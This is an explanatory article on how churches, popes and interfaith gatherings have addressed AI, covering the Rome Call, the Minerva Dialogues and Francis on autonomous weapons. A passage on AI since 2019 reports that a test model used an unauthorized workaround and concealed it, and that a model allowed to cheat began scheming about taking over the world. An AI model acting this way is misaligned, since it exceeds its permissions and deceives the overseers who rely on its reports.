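# Religious institutions' statements on advanced AI and threats to humanity

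## Who speaks for a religion, and what counts as a threat to humanity

Since 2019, churches, Vatican offices, popes and interfaith gatherings have issued declarations on artificial intelligence (AI). American evangelical leaders published a statement of principles in 2019, and a Vatican academy followed in 2020 with the Rome Call for AI Ethics, in partnership with IBM and Microsoft. In 2025, two Vatican departments published a long note, *Antiqua et Nova*. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope), *Magnifica Humanitas*. Most of these texts deal with work, war, truth and inequality. Some also discuss whether AI could kill people on a vast scale or end humanity.

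The texts differ greatly in authority. A reader who does not know this can easily mistake one cardinal's signature for the position of the Catholic Church, or a pope's aside to a reporter for doctrine. The writers also mean different things by a threat to humanity, sometimes within a single paragraph.

### Whom each kind of text binds

The Catholic Church has one teaching authority, the magisterium. Only the pope and the bishops in communion with him can teach with binding force, as the Catholic Health Association's *A Closer Look at the Authority of Church Teachings* explains. The Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964) requires Catholics to give the pope "religious submission of mind and will", even when he is not claiming infallibility. Infallible teaching is much rarer. To teach infallibly, the pope must proclaim a doctrine of faith or morals by a definitive act, and his infallibility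 extends only as far as what the Church holds God to have revealed. No pope has taught infallibly about AI, and a forecast about machines seems unlikely ever to meet these conditions.

Below that level, Catholics have to judge how much weight a text carries. The Second Vatican Council told them to consider the character of the document, how often the pope repeats the point, and his manner of speaking. Catholic reference guides use the first criterion to rank types of document, but their rankings differ somewhat. The broadcaster EWTN puts the motu proprio, a decree that a pope issues on his own initiative, first, while InfoVaticana's *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025) puts it fifth. Both place encyclicals in the top three. Homilies carry less weight. EWTN lists them among papal addresses, below encyclicals, and InfoVaticana says that Catholics owe them respect but not religious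 assent.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclical | The pope, writing mainly to bishops but also to all Catholics and often to everyone | Catholics, who owe its teaching religious assent |
| Doctrinal note | Vatican departments, with the pope's approval | Catholics, with less weight than an encyclical |
| Papal speech | The pope, to a particular audience | Catholics owe it respect, and more where the pope restates established teaching |
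| Answer to a journalist | The pope, usually unscripted | Nobody |
| Resolution of a denomination | Delegates who vote at a church assembly | Depends on the denomination; Baptist congregations govern themselves, so a Baptist resolution binds none of them |
| Open letter | The individuals who sign it | Nobody, and the signatories normally speak only for themselves |

Rank is a less reliable guide to authority than the table suggests, because one document can contain statements with different levels of authority. The Diocese of Charleston (2019) warns that Church texts almost always do, and that some of their remarks may not require assent. The Catholic theologian Gaillardetz similarly distinguishes binding doctrine in encyclicals from the theological reflection around it. This distinction matters for AI because a Catholic can disagree with the pope about how fast AI will improve, or how likely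 it is to escape control, without rejecting the faith. Those are judgements about the world, whereas the equal worth of every person is Catholic doctrine.

Even a religion with a single teaching authority may not speak with one voice. In *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior Vatican official, told the ethicist Brian Green that the Vatican was "not the most coordinated administrative unit" and that different people were doing different things about AI. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held conferences, the education office worked through the universities, and the Pontifical Academy for Life took on the Rome Call. In Religion News Service's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say on the future of AI* (2024), the priest and philosopher Philip Larrey likewise described individuals using their own networks and friendships rather than an organized campaign.

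Tighe also told Green that when his colleagues prepared a response to the internet, they put the positive points first to avoid a headline saying the Vatican had condemned it. A warm opening about technology is therefore a poor guide to how worried a Vatican writer is.

### Religions without a headquarters

None of the other religious groups covered here has an authority comparable to the Catholic magisterium. Evangelicals, who are Protestants who strongly emphasize personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, belong to many denominations and independent congregations, and no office can commit them all. In Judaism, a rabbi's rulings apply only to those who accept them. A Sunni Muslim scholar's fatwa is a legal opinion that other scholars are free to contradict, while most Shia Muslims follow a senior cleric of their own choosing. Buddhist orders govern themselves, and the Dalai Lama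 has no authority over Buddhists outside the Tibetan tradition. So when a rabbi, an imam or a monk signs a declaration on AI, the signature shows that someone within that religion can hold the view in good conscience, but it is very little evidence of how many others do.

This partly explains why Catholic texts get so much of the attention. Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026) quotes the Catholic writer James Keating, who thinks no other global body can bring morality and human dignity into the debate. That seems too strong, because technology executives told Elias Wachtel of The Atlantic in April 2026 that they would happily talk to other faiths. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, said he would accept an invitation from a council of important Buddhists, but none had come. The Catholic Church has a central point of contact,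 about 1.4 billion members and officials who made the effort to engage. None of that gives it power over companies or governments. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago told Wachtel, "We don't want to impose; we only propose."

### The Minerva Dialogues

Much of that effort went into the Minerva Dialogues, annual closed-door meetings between church officials and technology executives that began in Rome in 2016. They are named after the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. In 1633, the Inquisition made Galileo renounce his belief that the Earth goes round the Sun in the same complex. Hoffman told The Atlantic that it felt "a little bit weird" to walk in voluntarily past portraits of inquisitors.

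Accounts differ on who made the first approach. According to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, Hoffman and other executives approached a French priest, Éric Salobir, at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked how to reach the Vatican. Tighe, who attended the first meeting, remembers that they "wanted to alert us to something that was coming". In Wachtel's account, the Vatican made the invitation, and Salobir came to Hoffman in California. The two accounts may describe different moments. Tighe told Green that AI was first raised seriously with Vatican staff in these conversations, so the industry helped to put the subject on the Church's agenda.

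Participants have included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Vatican officials, theologians and ethicists have taken part for the church. The discussions have covered present concerns as well as distant dangers. Tighe told The Irish Times that during one session on AI in medicine, it struck him that better diagnosis would be wonderful for some patients but would widen the gap between them and everyone else unless unequal healthcare was fixed first. There have also been contacts outside these meetings. In Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026), Father Brendan McGuire, a parish priest with a background in computing, describes seven to nine years of small private talks with several companies.

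Both sides gain from these dialogues, which is a reason for some caution. Executives get to look as though they take ethics seriously, and the Church, which has lost much of its moral standing in the West, gets a hearing. Cupich conceded to The Atlantic that companies might manipulate the relationship, though he thinks the Church should stay in it. The two sides do influence each other. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, consulted a priest, a bishop and a theologian on the document that sets out Claude's values. But because the dialogues are private, outsiders can rarely trace a particular sentence in a Vatican text or a particular company decision back to them.

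### Human dignity and the image of God

In these texts, human dignity is the equal worth of every person, regardless of abilities, achievements or usefulness. Jewish and Christian writers ground it in the first chapter of Genesis, where God creates human beings in his own image. Muslims can draw a similar idea from the Qur'an's teaching that God honoured the children of Adam, and Buddhists, who have no creator God, usually start from the suffering of all beings that can feel. Tighe told Green that Christian and humanist accounts of dignity can complement each other, and this is why church texts so often address people who do not believe in God.

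The Vatican note calls intelligence an essential aspect of how God made humans in his image, but it takes "rational" to include willing, loving, choosing and desiring, along with the bodily life that goes with them. It adds that people live out the image when they cultivate and care for the world. If the image were only intelligence, a machine that reasoned better than we do would seem to have a better claim to it. On the note's view, a program that beats someone at chess or law exams does not lessen that person's worth. This is a reason not to rank people below machines, but it doesn't make them safe from machines, since an AI system could kill people even if everyone accepted their dignity.

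Pope Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, asked his audience to make the dignity of every man and woman the key criterion for judging new technologies. A technology is ethically sound, he said, to the extent that it helps people respect that dignity and express it more fully. He applied this criterion to algorithms that judge individuals from data about their past. He objected that such data may contain society's prejudices, that "a person's fundamental value cannot be measured by data alone", and that people can change.

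An exchange that Hoffman described to The Atlantic shows how far this is from Silicon Valley's usual habits. At one of the dialogues, he wondered aloud whether AI might hand down fairer criminal sentences than human judges once the technical problems were solved. A Catholic participant asked whether humans don't have a right to be judged by humans. That question is about what the defendant is owed, so more accurate software would not settle it, though it could answer Hoffman's question about results.

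Someone who reasons this way first asks what a technology does to the person it affects, and only later how many people it might harm and how likely that is. This helps them notice wrongs that casualty estimates leave out, but it is a poor way to decide how much to worry about extinction, because the test doesn't include probabilities. So a writer who spends many pages on hiring, friendship and sentencing before reaching extinction doesn't necessarily think extinction is unlikely.

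### Four kinds of threat

It helps to keep apart four dangers that religious texts often run together.

- Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, as when a terrorist group gets a chatbot to help it make a contagious virus.
- AI in war includes lethal autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a human deciding on each strike, as when a swarm of drones mistakes a column of refugees for a military convoy.
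- Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against human intentions and that nobody can stop or correct, as when a system running a power grid locks out the engineers who try to switch it off.
- Slow displacement or devaluing has no single moment of disaster, as when employers, courts and lonely people turn to machines one by one until hardly anyone needs another human being.

The remedies for these four threats have little in common. Limits on who can use a powerful model may stop a terrorist but not a general who is authorized to use it. A weapons treaty does not help lonely people. Loss of control calls for either technical work on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend) or a decision not to build the system. A text that warns of "the dangers of AI" and proposes one remedy usually addresses only one of the four.

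Threats also differ in scale. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or the collapse of societies. An existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Misuse and war could clearly be catastrophic. People who fear extinction from AI mostly worry about losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to do any intellectual task that humans can, or a superintelligence, which would far exceed humans at nearly all such tasks. AI companies and researchers talk about building both. Slow displacement could happen without killing anyone, but it would also be existential if people gave up their say over the future and could never get it back.

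The word "humanity" is also ambiguous, since it can mean all human beings or the quality of being humane. The Vatican note reports a fear that AGI and superintelligence "could one day eclipse the human person", which could refer to extinction, redundancy or a loss of self-respect. Some Catholic thinkers specify which they mean. Michael Hanby, a professor at the Catholic University of America, told The Atlantic that he worries less about an AI apocalypse than about the likelihood that immersion in the technology will "dehumanize us".

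### How far AI has come since 2019

The earliest declarations date from 2019 and 2020, when most AI in everyday use was what the Vatican note calls "narrow", used for tasks such as translating a text, sorting images or predicting the path of a storm. Even in December 2021, Tighe told Green that some people were responding to a science-fiction version of AI. The Irish Times treats OpenAI's release of ChatGPT a year later as the turning point in public attention.

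By the end of 2026 the leading AI systems carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision, and they do not always stay within their instructions. The Atlantic reported in April 2026 on a test of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Researchers asked it to delete some files but had failed to give it the right tool. It used an unauthorized workaround and did not tell them. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that in earlier research a version of Claude that was allowed to cheat soon began to scheme about taking over the world. These were laboratory tests and nobody was harmed, but they are small, real examples of what loss of control would involve. Military use is an equally concrete concern. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated.

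At the Vatican launch of the encyclical in May, Olah called aspects of advanced AI "mysterious, even unsettling", according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. He said researchers keep finding behaviour in their models that they do not fully understand. Describing AI as a tool that is dangerous only in the wrong hands was fairly accurate for the systems of 2020, but in a 2026 text that description omits a danger that the developers themselves report.

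## The Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2020 to 2024

The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call, a short pledge with six principles, on 28 February 2020. The academy is a Vatican institute that studies questions in science and law that bear on the Church's teaching on human life, and it had devoted its assembly that week to AI. Catholic World Report counted 356 participants from 41 countries at the assembly's workshop. The RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* lists the five people who signed on the last morning: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paola Pisano, then Italy's minister of innovation. David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament, gave an address but is not on the list.

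The academy and the Italian government drafted the Rome Call with technology firms including Microsoft and IBM, according to Word&Way's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican Joined Religious Leaders to Change the Narrative*. In the same week, a children's hospital owned by the Holy See announced a joint AI project with IBM, Catholic News Agency reported. There is nothing scandalous in this, but the first two corporate signatories were promising to follow principles they had helped to shape.

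### What the drafters wanted

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) does not mention God. It bases human dignity on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose first article declares all human beings "free and equal in dignity and rights", rather than on the belief that humans are made in the image of God. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told Religion News Service that the document does not take the point of view of any one religion. People with very different religious beliefs could therefore sign it later. But the Call offers no argument for equal human worth to readers who doubt it.

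The Rome Call has an introduction and then covers three areas: ethics, education and rights. On ethics, it says technological progress is real only if it leaves nobody out, aims at the good of humankind and of each person, and cares for the planet. It also says people must know when they are dealing with a machine. On education, it calls for school courses that combine the humanities with science and technology, and for offline services for old people as other services go digital.

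The Rome Call came closest to policy in its section on rights. It proposed a "duty of explanation", so that people could learn the logic and purpose of the algorithms that make decisions. It also called for new regulation of technologies with a higher risk of harming human rights, such as facial recognition.

The Rome Call says little about who should control AI. It expresses hope for a consensus among politicians, UN agencies, researchers, universities and non-governmental organizations about which principles to build into the technology. The list omits companies and religions, although a religious body issued the Call and companies signed it. The Call also does not discuss what should happen if a few firms own the most powerful systems.

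### The six principles

Each principle is a line or two long. Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021, and it now promotes the Call. *The call*, a page on the foundation's website, gives a shorter version that doesn't always match the original.

The Call's first principle is transparency: "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". A bank could comply by telling a rejected applicant which facts counted against them. An outsider can easily check that the applicant got an explanation, but needs access to the software to check whether it is true. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are harder to explain because even their developers cannot fully explain why they give a particular answer. The words "in principle" excuse companies from explaining such answers. The foundation's version, that AI systems must be "understandable to all", allows no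 such exception, and no current chatbot meets it.

The Rome Call defines inclusion as considering everyone's needs so that all can benefit. The maker of a dictation program would have to test it on people with strong accents or speech impairments, and outsiders could run the same tests. But the Rome Call does not specify how much worse the program may work for some users before the company has broken its promise.

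Under the Call's responsibility principle, those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency". This wording is nearly circular, and a company could hardly fail a check against it. The foundation's version, "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does", is much better. A hospital that uses a diagnostic program could name the doctor who answers for the program's mistakes, and a patient could ask for the name. Neither version specifies what the hospital would then owe the patient.

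Impartiality means not creating or acting according to bias. Researchers must decide what counts as bias before they can measure it, and deciding is the harder part. Suppose that 80% of loan applicants in one district would repay, and 50% in another. A program that predicted every case correctly would approve 80% of applicants in the first district and 50% in the second. To equalize the rates, the bank would have to refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who wouldn't. A company can pass a test of accuracy and fail a test of equal approval rates, or the reverse, and the Call gives no guidance on choosing between them.

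Reliability is probably the easiest principle to test, since engineers can count errors. The Rome Call states only that AI systems "must be able to work reliably", without specifying how reliably or at what, so a drone that hits its chosen target 99 times in 100 would count as reliable.

The last principle covers security and privacy. A company would have to keep intruders out of its systems and handle users' data properly. In the European Union, data protection authorities can already investigate companies over personal data and fine them, but that power comes from the law rather than the Call.

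The text of the Call provides for no inspector, deadline or penalty. Its organizers have since described the commitment in stronger terms than the original wording supports. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023), a press release the UN agency published in January 2023, stated that the Call "binds its signatories to comply".

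### Algorethics

The Rome Call describes its approach as "algor-ethics", now usually written "algorethics", which means building ethics into a system from the start of its design. The word is closely tied to Paolo Benanti, a priest who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. He is scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which counts him "among the main inspirers" of the Call. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed him to an advisory body on AI.

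At the Vatican in January 2023, Benanti described algorethics as a problem of translation. Because algorithms work with numerical values and ethics deals with moral ones, someone has to create a language that turns moral values into something a machine can compute. For example, if a firm wants its hiring software to treat men and women fairly, an engineer could give it a computable rule that keeps their rejection rates within five percentage points of each other. But a person has to choose rejection rates over some other measure, and five points over two, and the software cannot determine whether those choices are good. Benanti seems to accept this, having called the human being "the true expert and bearer of values".

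Algorethics overlaps with alignment but covers only part of it. Benanti's translation is about stating the right values in a usable form. Developers of large language models mostly train them on examples and feedback instead of writing rules for them to execute, and a model may learn something other than what its developers meant. A company could agree with Benanti about every value and still release a system that doesn't follow those values.

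### From universities to other religions

Eight universities, including ones in Warsaw and Johannesburg, signed the Call at a meeting at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana in October 2022, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024). Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it at the Vatican on 10 January 2023. They included Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, who signed on behalf of Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, the head of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates.

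The guests' remarks included the theology that the drafters had left out. Weisz said that humanity's wisdom, AI included, comes from its creation in the image of God, and that Jews should bless it. But Weisz saw "an existential danger" to humanity without moral guidance from the Creator. The rabbi did not explain how this danger would arise. The phrase follows a warning about the "uniqueness and vocation" of the human person, so it may well refer to people forgetting what they are rather than to their deaths. Abdallah bin Bayyah said in a video message that Islam encourages the search for knowledge, and that religions want innovation to preserve human dignity and protect life. Francis, who received the group that day, said that no algorithm should decide the fate of an asylum seeker.

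Chuck Robbins, chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, signed the Rome Call for the company on 24 April 2024. Paglia welcomed the signing in the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). Six days later, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England. Light of Truth reported that Welby praised the Call for emphasizing "the dignity of every human being amid technological change".

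### Hiroshima, July 2024

The organizers had planned a ceremony in Japan with leaders of Eastern religions for July 2023, but it took place a year late, on 9 and 10 July 2024, in Hiroshima. The foundation chose the city because it had become a symbol of what technology can destroy when people use it for evil, and religious leaders would promise there to direct today's most important technology towards good. They held a moment's silence in front of the ruined dome that commemorates the 140,000 people killed by the atomic bomb, according to SpaceDaily's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024).

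The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counted eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. In Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the Japanese hosts listed Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith among the Asian religions that took part. The press office also argued that the Call represents most people on the planet, because 85 percent identify with a religion and leaders of all the major religions have signed it. This doesn't follow, since hardly any of those people had a say in it.

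Some of the speakers talked about weapons and survival. Francis (2024), in *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, repeated an earlier appeal to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The Star's *Involve peacemakers when developing AI, tech giants urged* (2024) quoted Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah as saying that "there is no alternative to peace except annihilation", though he seems to have been talking about war in general. The Sikh leader Mohinder Singh said that AI "should never, ever exploit or destroy God's creation". Others were more optimistic. Weisz told the meeting that AI strengthens faith in God, and Paglia hoped that technology would help to reconcile peoples. Word&Way reported that the participants focused on how AI could help peace rather than on its potential to bring about an apocalypse.

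The meeting produced two new documents, the Hiroshima Appeal and the Hiroshima Addendum, which accounts sometimes confuse. Word&Way reports that Benanti presented the Appeal, while the Holy See Press Office reports that he presented the Addendum.

The *Hiroshima Addendum* applies the six principles to generative AI. The organizers announced that it would become an integral part of the Call. It is more specific than the original on two points. Users must be able to recognize at once that a machine made something, and there should be standards for certifying where a picture, video or recording came from. This specificity is an improvement because anyone can check whether a company labels its output. The rest calls in more general terms for respect for different cultures and languages, robust systems and attention to environmental impact.

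The organizing partners sounded much more alarmed in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal*. They described drones that attack without human judgement, and saw "a real danger" that governments will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. They wanted all armed conflicts to stop and all nuclear weapons abolished, and they asked the world to avoid any use of AI "to harm or destroy life". Taken literally, this last request would forbid an army to use AI for targeting even if a human approved every strike, which goes well beyond a ban on autonomous weapons. They based the appeal on the Golden Rule, that people should not do to others what they don't want done to themselves.

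### Catastrophe, loss of control and extinction

The 2020 text does not contain the words "catastrophe", "extinction", "survival", "weapon", "superintelligence" or "control". The word "risk" occurs once, in the passage about human rights and facial recognition.

Of the possible threats to humanity from advanced AI, the Rome Call comes closest to addressing gradual displacement. It calls for innovation that supports people and does not gradually replace them with "technologies that behave like rational actors but are in no way human". It touches on misuse by ruling out the exploitation of vulnerable people and asking for strong digital security. Its only statement on war is a hope that AI will help to build and maintain peace, and it does not mention loss of control over AI.

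These were reasonable priorities for February 2020, when police forces were already using facial recognition and no company sold anything like today's AI agents. The July 2024 addendum is harder to excuse, because it deals mainly with fake content and doesn't mention systems that escape human control or chatbots that help someone make a weapon. By then, ChatGPT had been public for more than a year and a half, and the heads of several leading AI companies had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

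The appeal fills part of this gap, since a nuclear war that began on a computer's judgement could kill many millions of people. It also links the Call to "the sustainability of the human race". But the danger it describes comes from governments handing a decision over to a machine, which they can choose not to do. It does not consider a machine that takes the decision without permission. The appeal is separate from the Call, so a company that signed the Call did not thereby agree to anything in the appeal.

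### What a signature is worth

The main objection appeared on the day of the launch. Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) quoted Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, who warned of "a trap of ethics-washing" and thought that technology companies needed binding, detailed policies to hold them accountable. The Next Web added that the Call's values were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's, and that critics saw such programmes as a way to avoid regulation. IBM noted that all six principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, so a company in its position could gain publicity by signing without having to change anything.

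The text gives less support to the suspicion about regulation. The Rome Call asks for new forms of regulation and calls legal rules indispensable "in some cases". A signatory that lobbied against every AI law would look hypocritical, though that may not deter it. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that the goals were "an impossible dream" because of technical limits and because cultures define things like bias and privacy differently. He has a point, as the loan example shows, but a company could at least publish the definition it uses and let others test it.

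The organizers reply that the Call is about practice. When the software company Salesforce signed in October 2025, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, said in the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) that the aim was to build ethics into how companies develop AI, and that listing abstract principles was not enough. Andrea Ciucci, the foundation's secretary general, presents the Call as a method of dialogue between institutions, universities, religions and companies, which is a fair description of what it has achieved. Ciucci also remarked after the Hiroshima meeting that if religions sit down to discuss theology "we will never get out of it alive", which helps to explain why they settled on a modest practical text. But dialogue does not answer Whittaker's objection, because no participant is responsible for making companies keep their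 commitments.

Evidence that signing changed what any company does is hard to find. The foundation's report for the year to October 2023 lists conferences, signings, promotional videos and a research paper on migrants, but no checks on signatories. The chipmaker Qualcomm, which joined in June 2025, said that the Call "complements" its existing principles, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). The closest thing to an example is Qualcomm's work on technology to certify the source and history of media content, which is very close to what the addendum recommends. But Qualcomm presents this work as an application of its own principles and does not credit the Call.

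The Call may have helped people inside these companies who wanted such measures anyway. Such help would leave little public trace, so the lack of evidence does not prove that the Call had no effect. Still, after more than six years, one would expect the organizers to have at least one good example.

The large technology companies that the organizers have announced as signatories are Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not among them, so even a strictly enforced Rome Call would leave out most of the companies that people have in mind when they worry about losing control of AI.

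### The foundation in 2025 and 2026

Apart from the Qualcomm and Salesforce signings, the foundation's recent work has mostly been partnerships, teaching and conferences. A three-year agreement with the University for Peace, which has a UN mandate, took effect in February 2026. It covers joint courses, research exchanges and publications, and Ciucci announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and interreligious dialogue, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026). The academy, the University for Peace and the Pontifical Lateran University also invited papers on AI and peace.

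On 25 May 2026, the day the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the academy held a conference in Rome with the consultancy Deloitte. Pegoraro said there that the Rome Call "finds very strong confirmation today" (RenAIssance Foundation, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026). The academy has a seat on the AI commission that Leo XIV set up in 2026 (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *Pope Leo XIV*). The six principles are also still used outside the Vatican. Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) reproduces them as a basis for discussion.

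Pope Leo XIV was less satisfied with principles, many of which he said are already known. At a meeting the academy organized on 30 October 2026, Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, said the world now needs institutions that can put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to hold people accountable. Whittaker wanted something similar in 2020, but the Call did not create such institutions. On 16 November the academy signed a new memorandum with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, three years after Lokmat Times' *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life sign MoU* (2023) reported an earlier one. The RenAIssance Foundation describes the new memorandum's purpose as closer cooperation on the ethics of AI, with a central role for interreligious dialogue.

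## Pope Francis on AI, war and human survival

Pope Francis praised the Rome Call, which asked companies for promises, but he also wanted governments to make binding law. He set out his views on AI mainly in a message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, a speech to the G7 leaders that June, and a message to the World Economic Forum in January 2025. In all three he gave more space to bias, work, education and truth than to killing.

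### Three messages to three audiences

Francis (2023) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* as the annual papal message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He addressed it to heads of state, religious leaders and "all the men and women of our time". He argued that nobody can assume AI will turn out well, because its effects depend on how it works and on what its owners and developers want from it. He thought it was not enough to presume that designers would behave ethically, and he wanted public bodies to examine the ethical problems and protect the people affected. His largest request was for an international treaty on AI.

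Francis was the first pope to address the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, according to the Associated Press' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024). Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, began by calling AI a tool, like the flint knives that our ancestors used both to cut hides and to kill each other. He added that, unlike a knife, which stays under the control of whoever holds it, an AI system can adapt to its task and make its own choices on the way to a goal. He said that people must therefore keep control over those choices, and that human dignity depends on it.

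Francis's example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It may use the prisoner's ethnic origin, schooling and credit rating, and a parking fine left unpaid years ago could count against the prisoner. As in his address to the Minerva Dialogues, Francis objected that people can change. He asked the leaders to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use, and told them that politics had to create the conditions for using AI well.

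Francis said in the speech that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts" and only rearranges what it finds. That was doubtful in 2024 and is wrong about today's systems. Listeners who believed it had little reason to worry about machines that outwit people.

Francis (2025) addressed *Message of the Holy Father to the Executive President* to Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum, whose annual meeting at Davos brings together political and business leaders. He argued that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, so the name is a misnomer. He worried about the technocratic paradigm, his term for letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide what matters. He asked governments and businesses to exercise "due diligence and vigilance" and to judge each use of AI by his usual test of human dignity, along with the common good.

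Francis did not mention weapons or a treaty at Davos, and he expected society to respond as the effects of AI "become clearer over time". Waiting to see the effects is sensible with hiring software, which a company can withdraw when complaints come in, but it is bad advice about irreversible harm.

### Where Francis speaks of survival

The word "survival" occurs once in the three texts. In the opening section of the Peace Day message, Francis wrote that advances in science and technology in general put many options into human hands, "including some that may pose a risk to our survival". In the next paragraph he wrote that digital technology also carries "grave risks", but he meant risks to justice and harmony among peoples. He therefore included AI in a wider group of technologies, some of which could threaten human survival, without saying that AI was one of them.

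Several other passages come close to the subject.

| Text | What Francis wrote | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Peace Day message | Some options "may pose a risk to our survival" | People who use science and technology of any kind |
| Peace Day message | Sophisticated weapons could end up "in the wrong hands" | Misuse by terrorists or by people who want to destabilize governments |
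| G7 speech | Atomic fusion could "reduce our planet to a pile of ashes" | Misuse of nuclear energy, which he compares with other tools |
| G7 speech | Good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control" of users or programmers | The machines themselves, though he names no disaster |
| Davos message | AI raises questions about "human safety" | Machines that give answers their programmers did not foresee |

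Francis came closest to describing loss of control in his remark about users and programmers. He added that AI programs would probably soon communicate directly with each other to improve their performance, and later in the speech he said that programmers find it difficult to understand how complex algorithms reach their results. He concluded only that complex tools will shape our lives even more than the knife shaped our ancestors' lives, though his observations could support a serious argument for worrying about superintelligence.

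Francis told the G7 that humanity would have "a future without hope" if people lost the ability to make decisions about their own lives and depended on the choices of machines. He was describing slow displacement rather than extinction. In the Peace Day message, the phrase "losing control over ourselves" refers to the risk that people who try to overcome every limit through technology may end up under a "technological dictatorship". It would be wrong to cite either text as a warning that AI could exterminate humanity. *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's doctrinal note of January 2025, later linked autonomous weapons to human survival much more directly.

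Francis drew his view of danger from older Catholic teaching on power that outruns responsibility. For the sentence about survival he cited *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, and he cited it again at the G7 when he said that humanity has often become an enemy of itself and of the planet. He also credited Pope Paul VI with observing in 1964 that such technology arouses both enthusiasm and fear, and at Davos he quoted the Second Vatican Council's view that justice and fraternity are worth more than technical advances. Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, ended a speech to weapons experts with the same thought, that the benefits of progress depend on whether responsibility and values develop along with it. This teaching attributes the danger to people whose power has outgrown their conscience, and does not obviously account for a machine that acts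 against the wishes of conscientious makers.

### The case against autonomous weapons

Weapons were the subject on which Francis was most specific. Diplomats for the Holy See (the pope and the central government of the Catholic Church, which also acts as a party in diplomacy) have developed his argument at the United Nations. It goes roughly like this:

1. Killing in war requires moral judgement about the particular case. The laws of war oblige soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, and to hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain.
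2. Someone who judges in this way makes a decision, which for Francis is more than a choice. To choose is to pick an option by set criteria or statistical inference. To decide, a person must also weigh values and the duties that follow from them.
3. Machines can only choose. Francis held that moral judgement is "more than a complex collection of algorithms", so nobody can program it into a weapon, and that a weapon can never be morally responsible.
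4. Therefore no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and people must keep real control over any weapon that could.

Suppose a drone's camera picks out a man carrying something long and metal. The software puts the probability that it is a rifle at 94%, and it fires because its threshold is 90%. A soldier with the same picture might think that a 6% chance of killing a farmer with a hoe is too high when waiting ten seconds would show what he is carrying.

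An engineer could raise the threshold or program the drone to wait, which shows that the third step contains two claims. The first, that machines judge badly, gets weaker as machines improve, and a program may one day apply the rules on civilian harm as well as most lieutenants do. Better software does not affect the second claim, that a machine cannot answer for what it has done.

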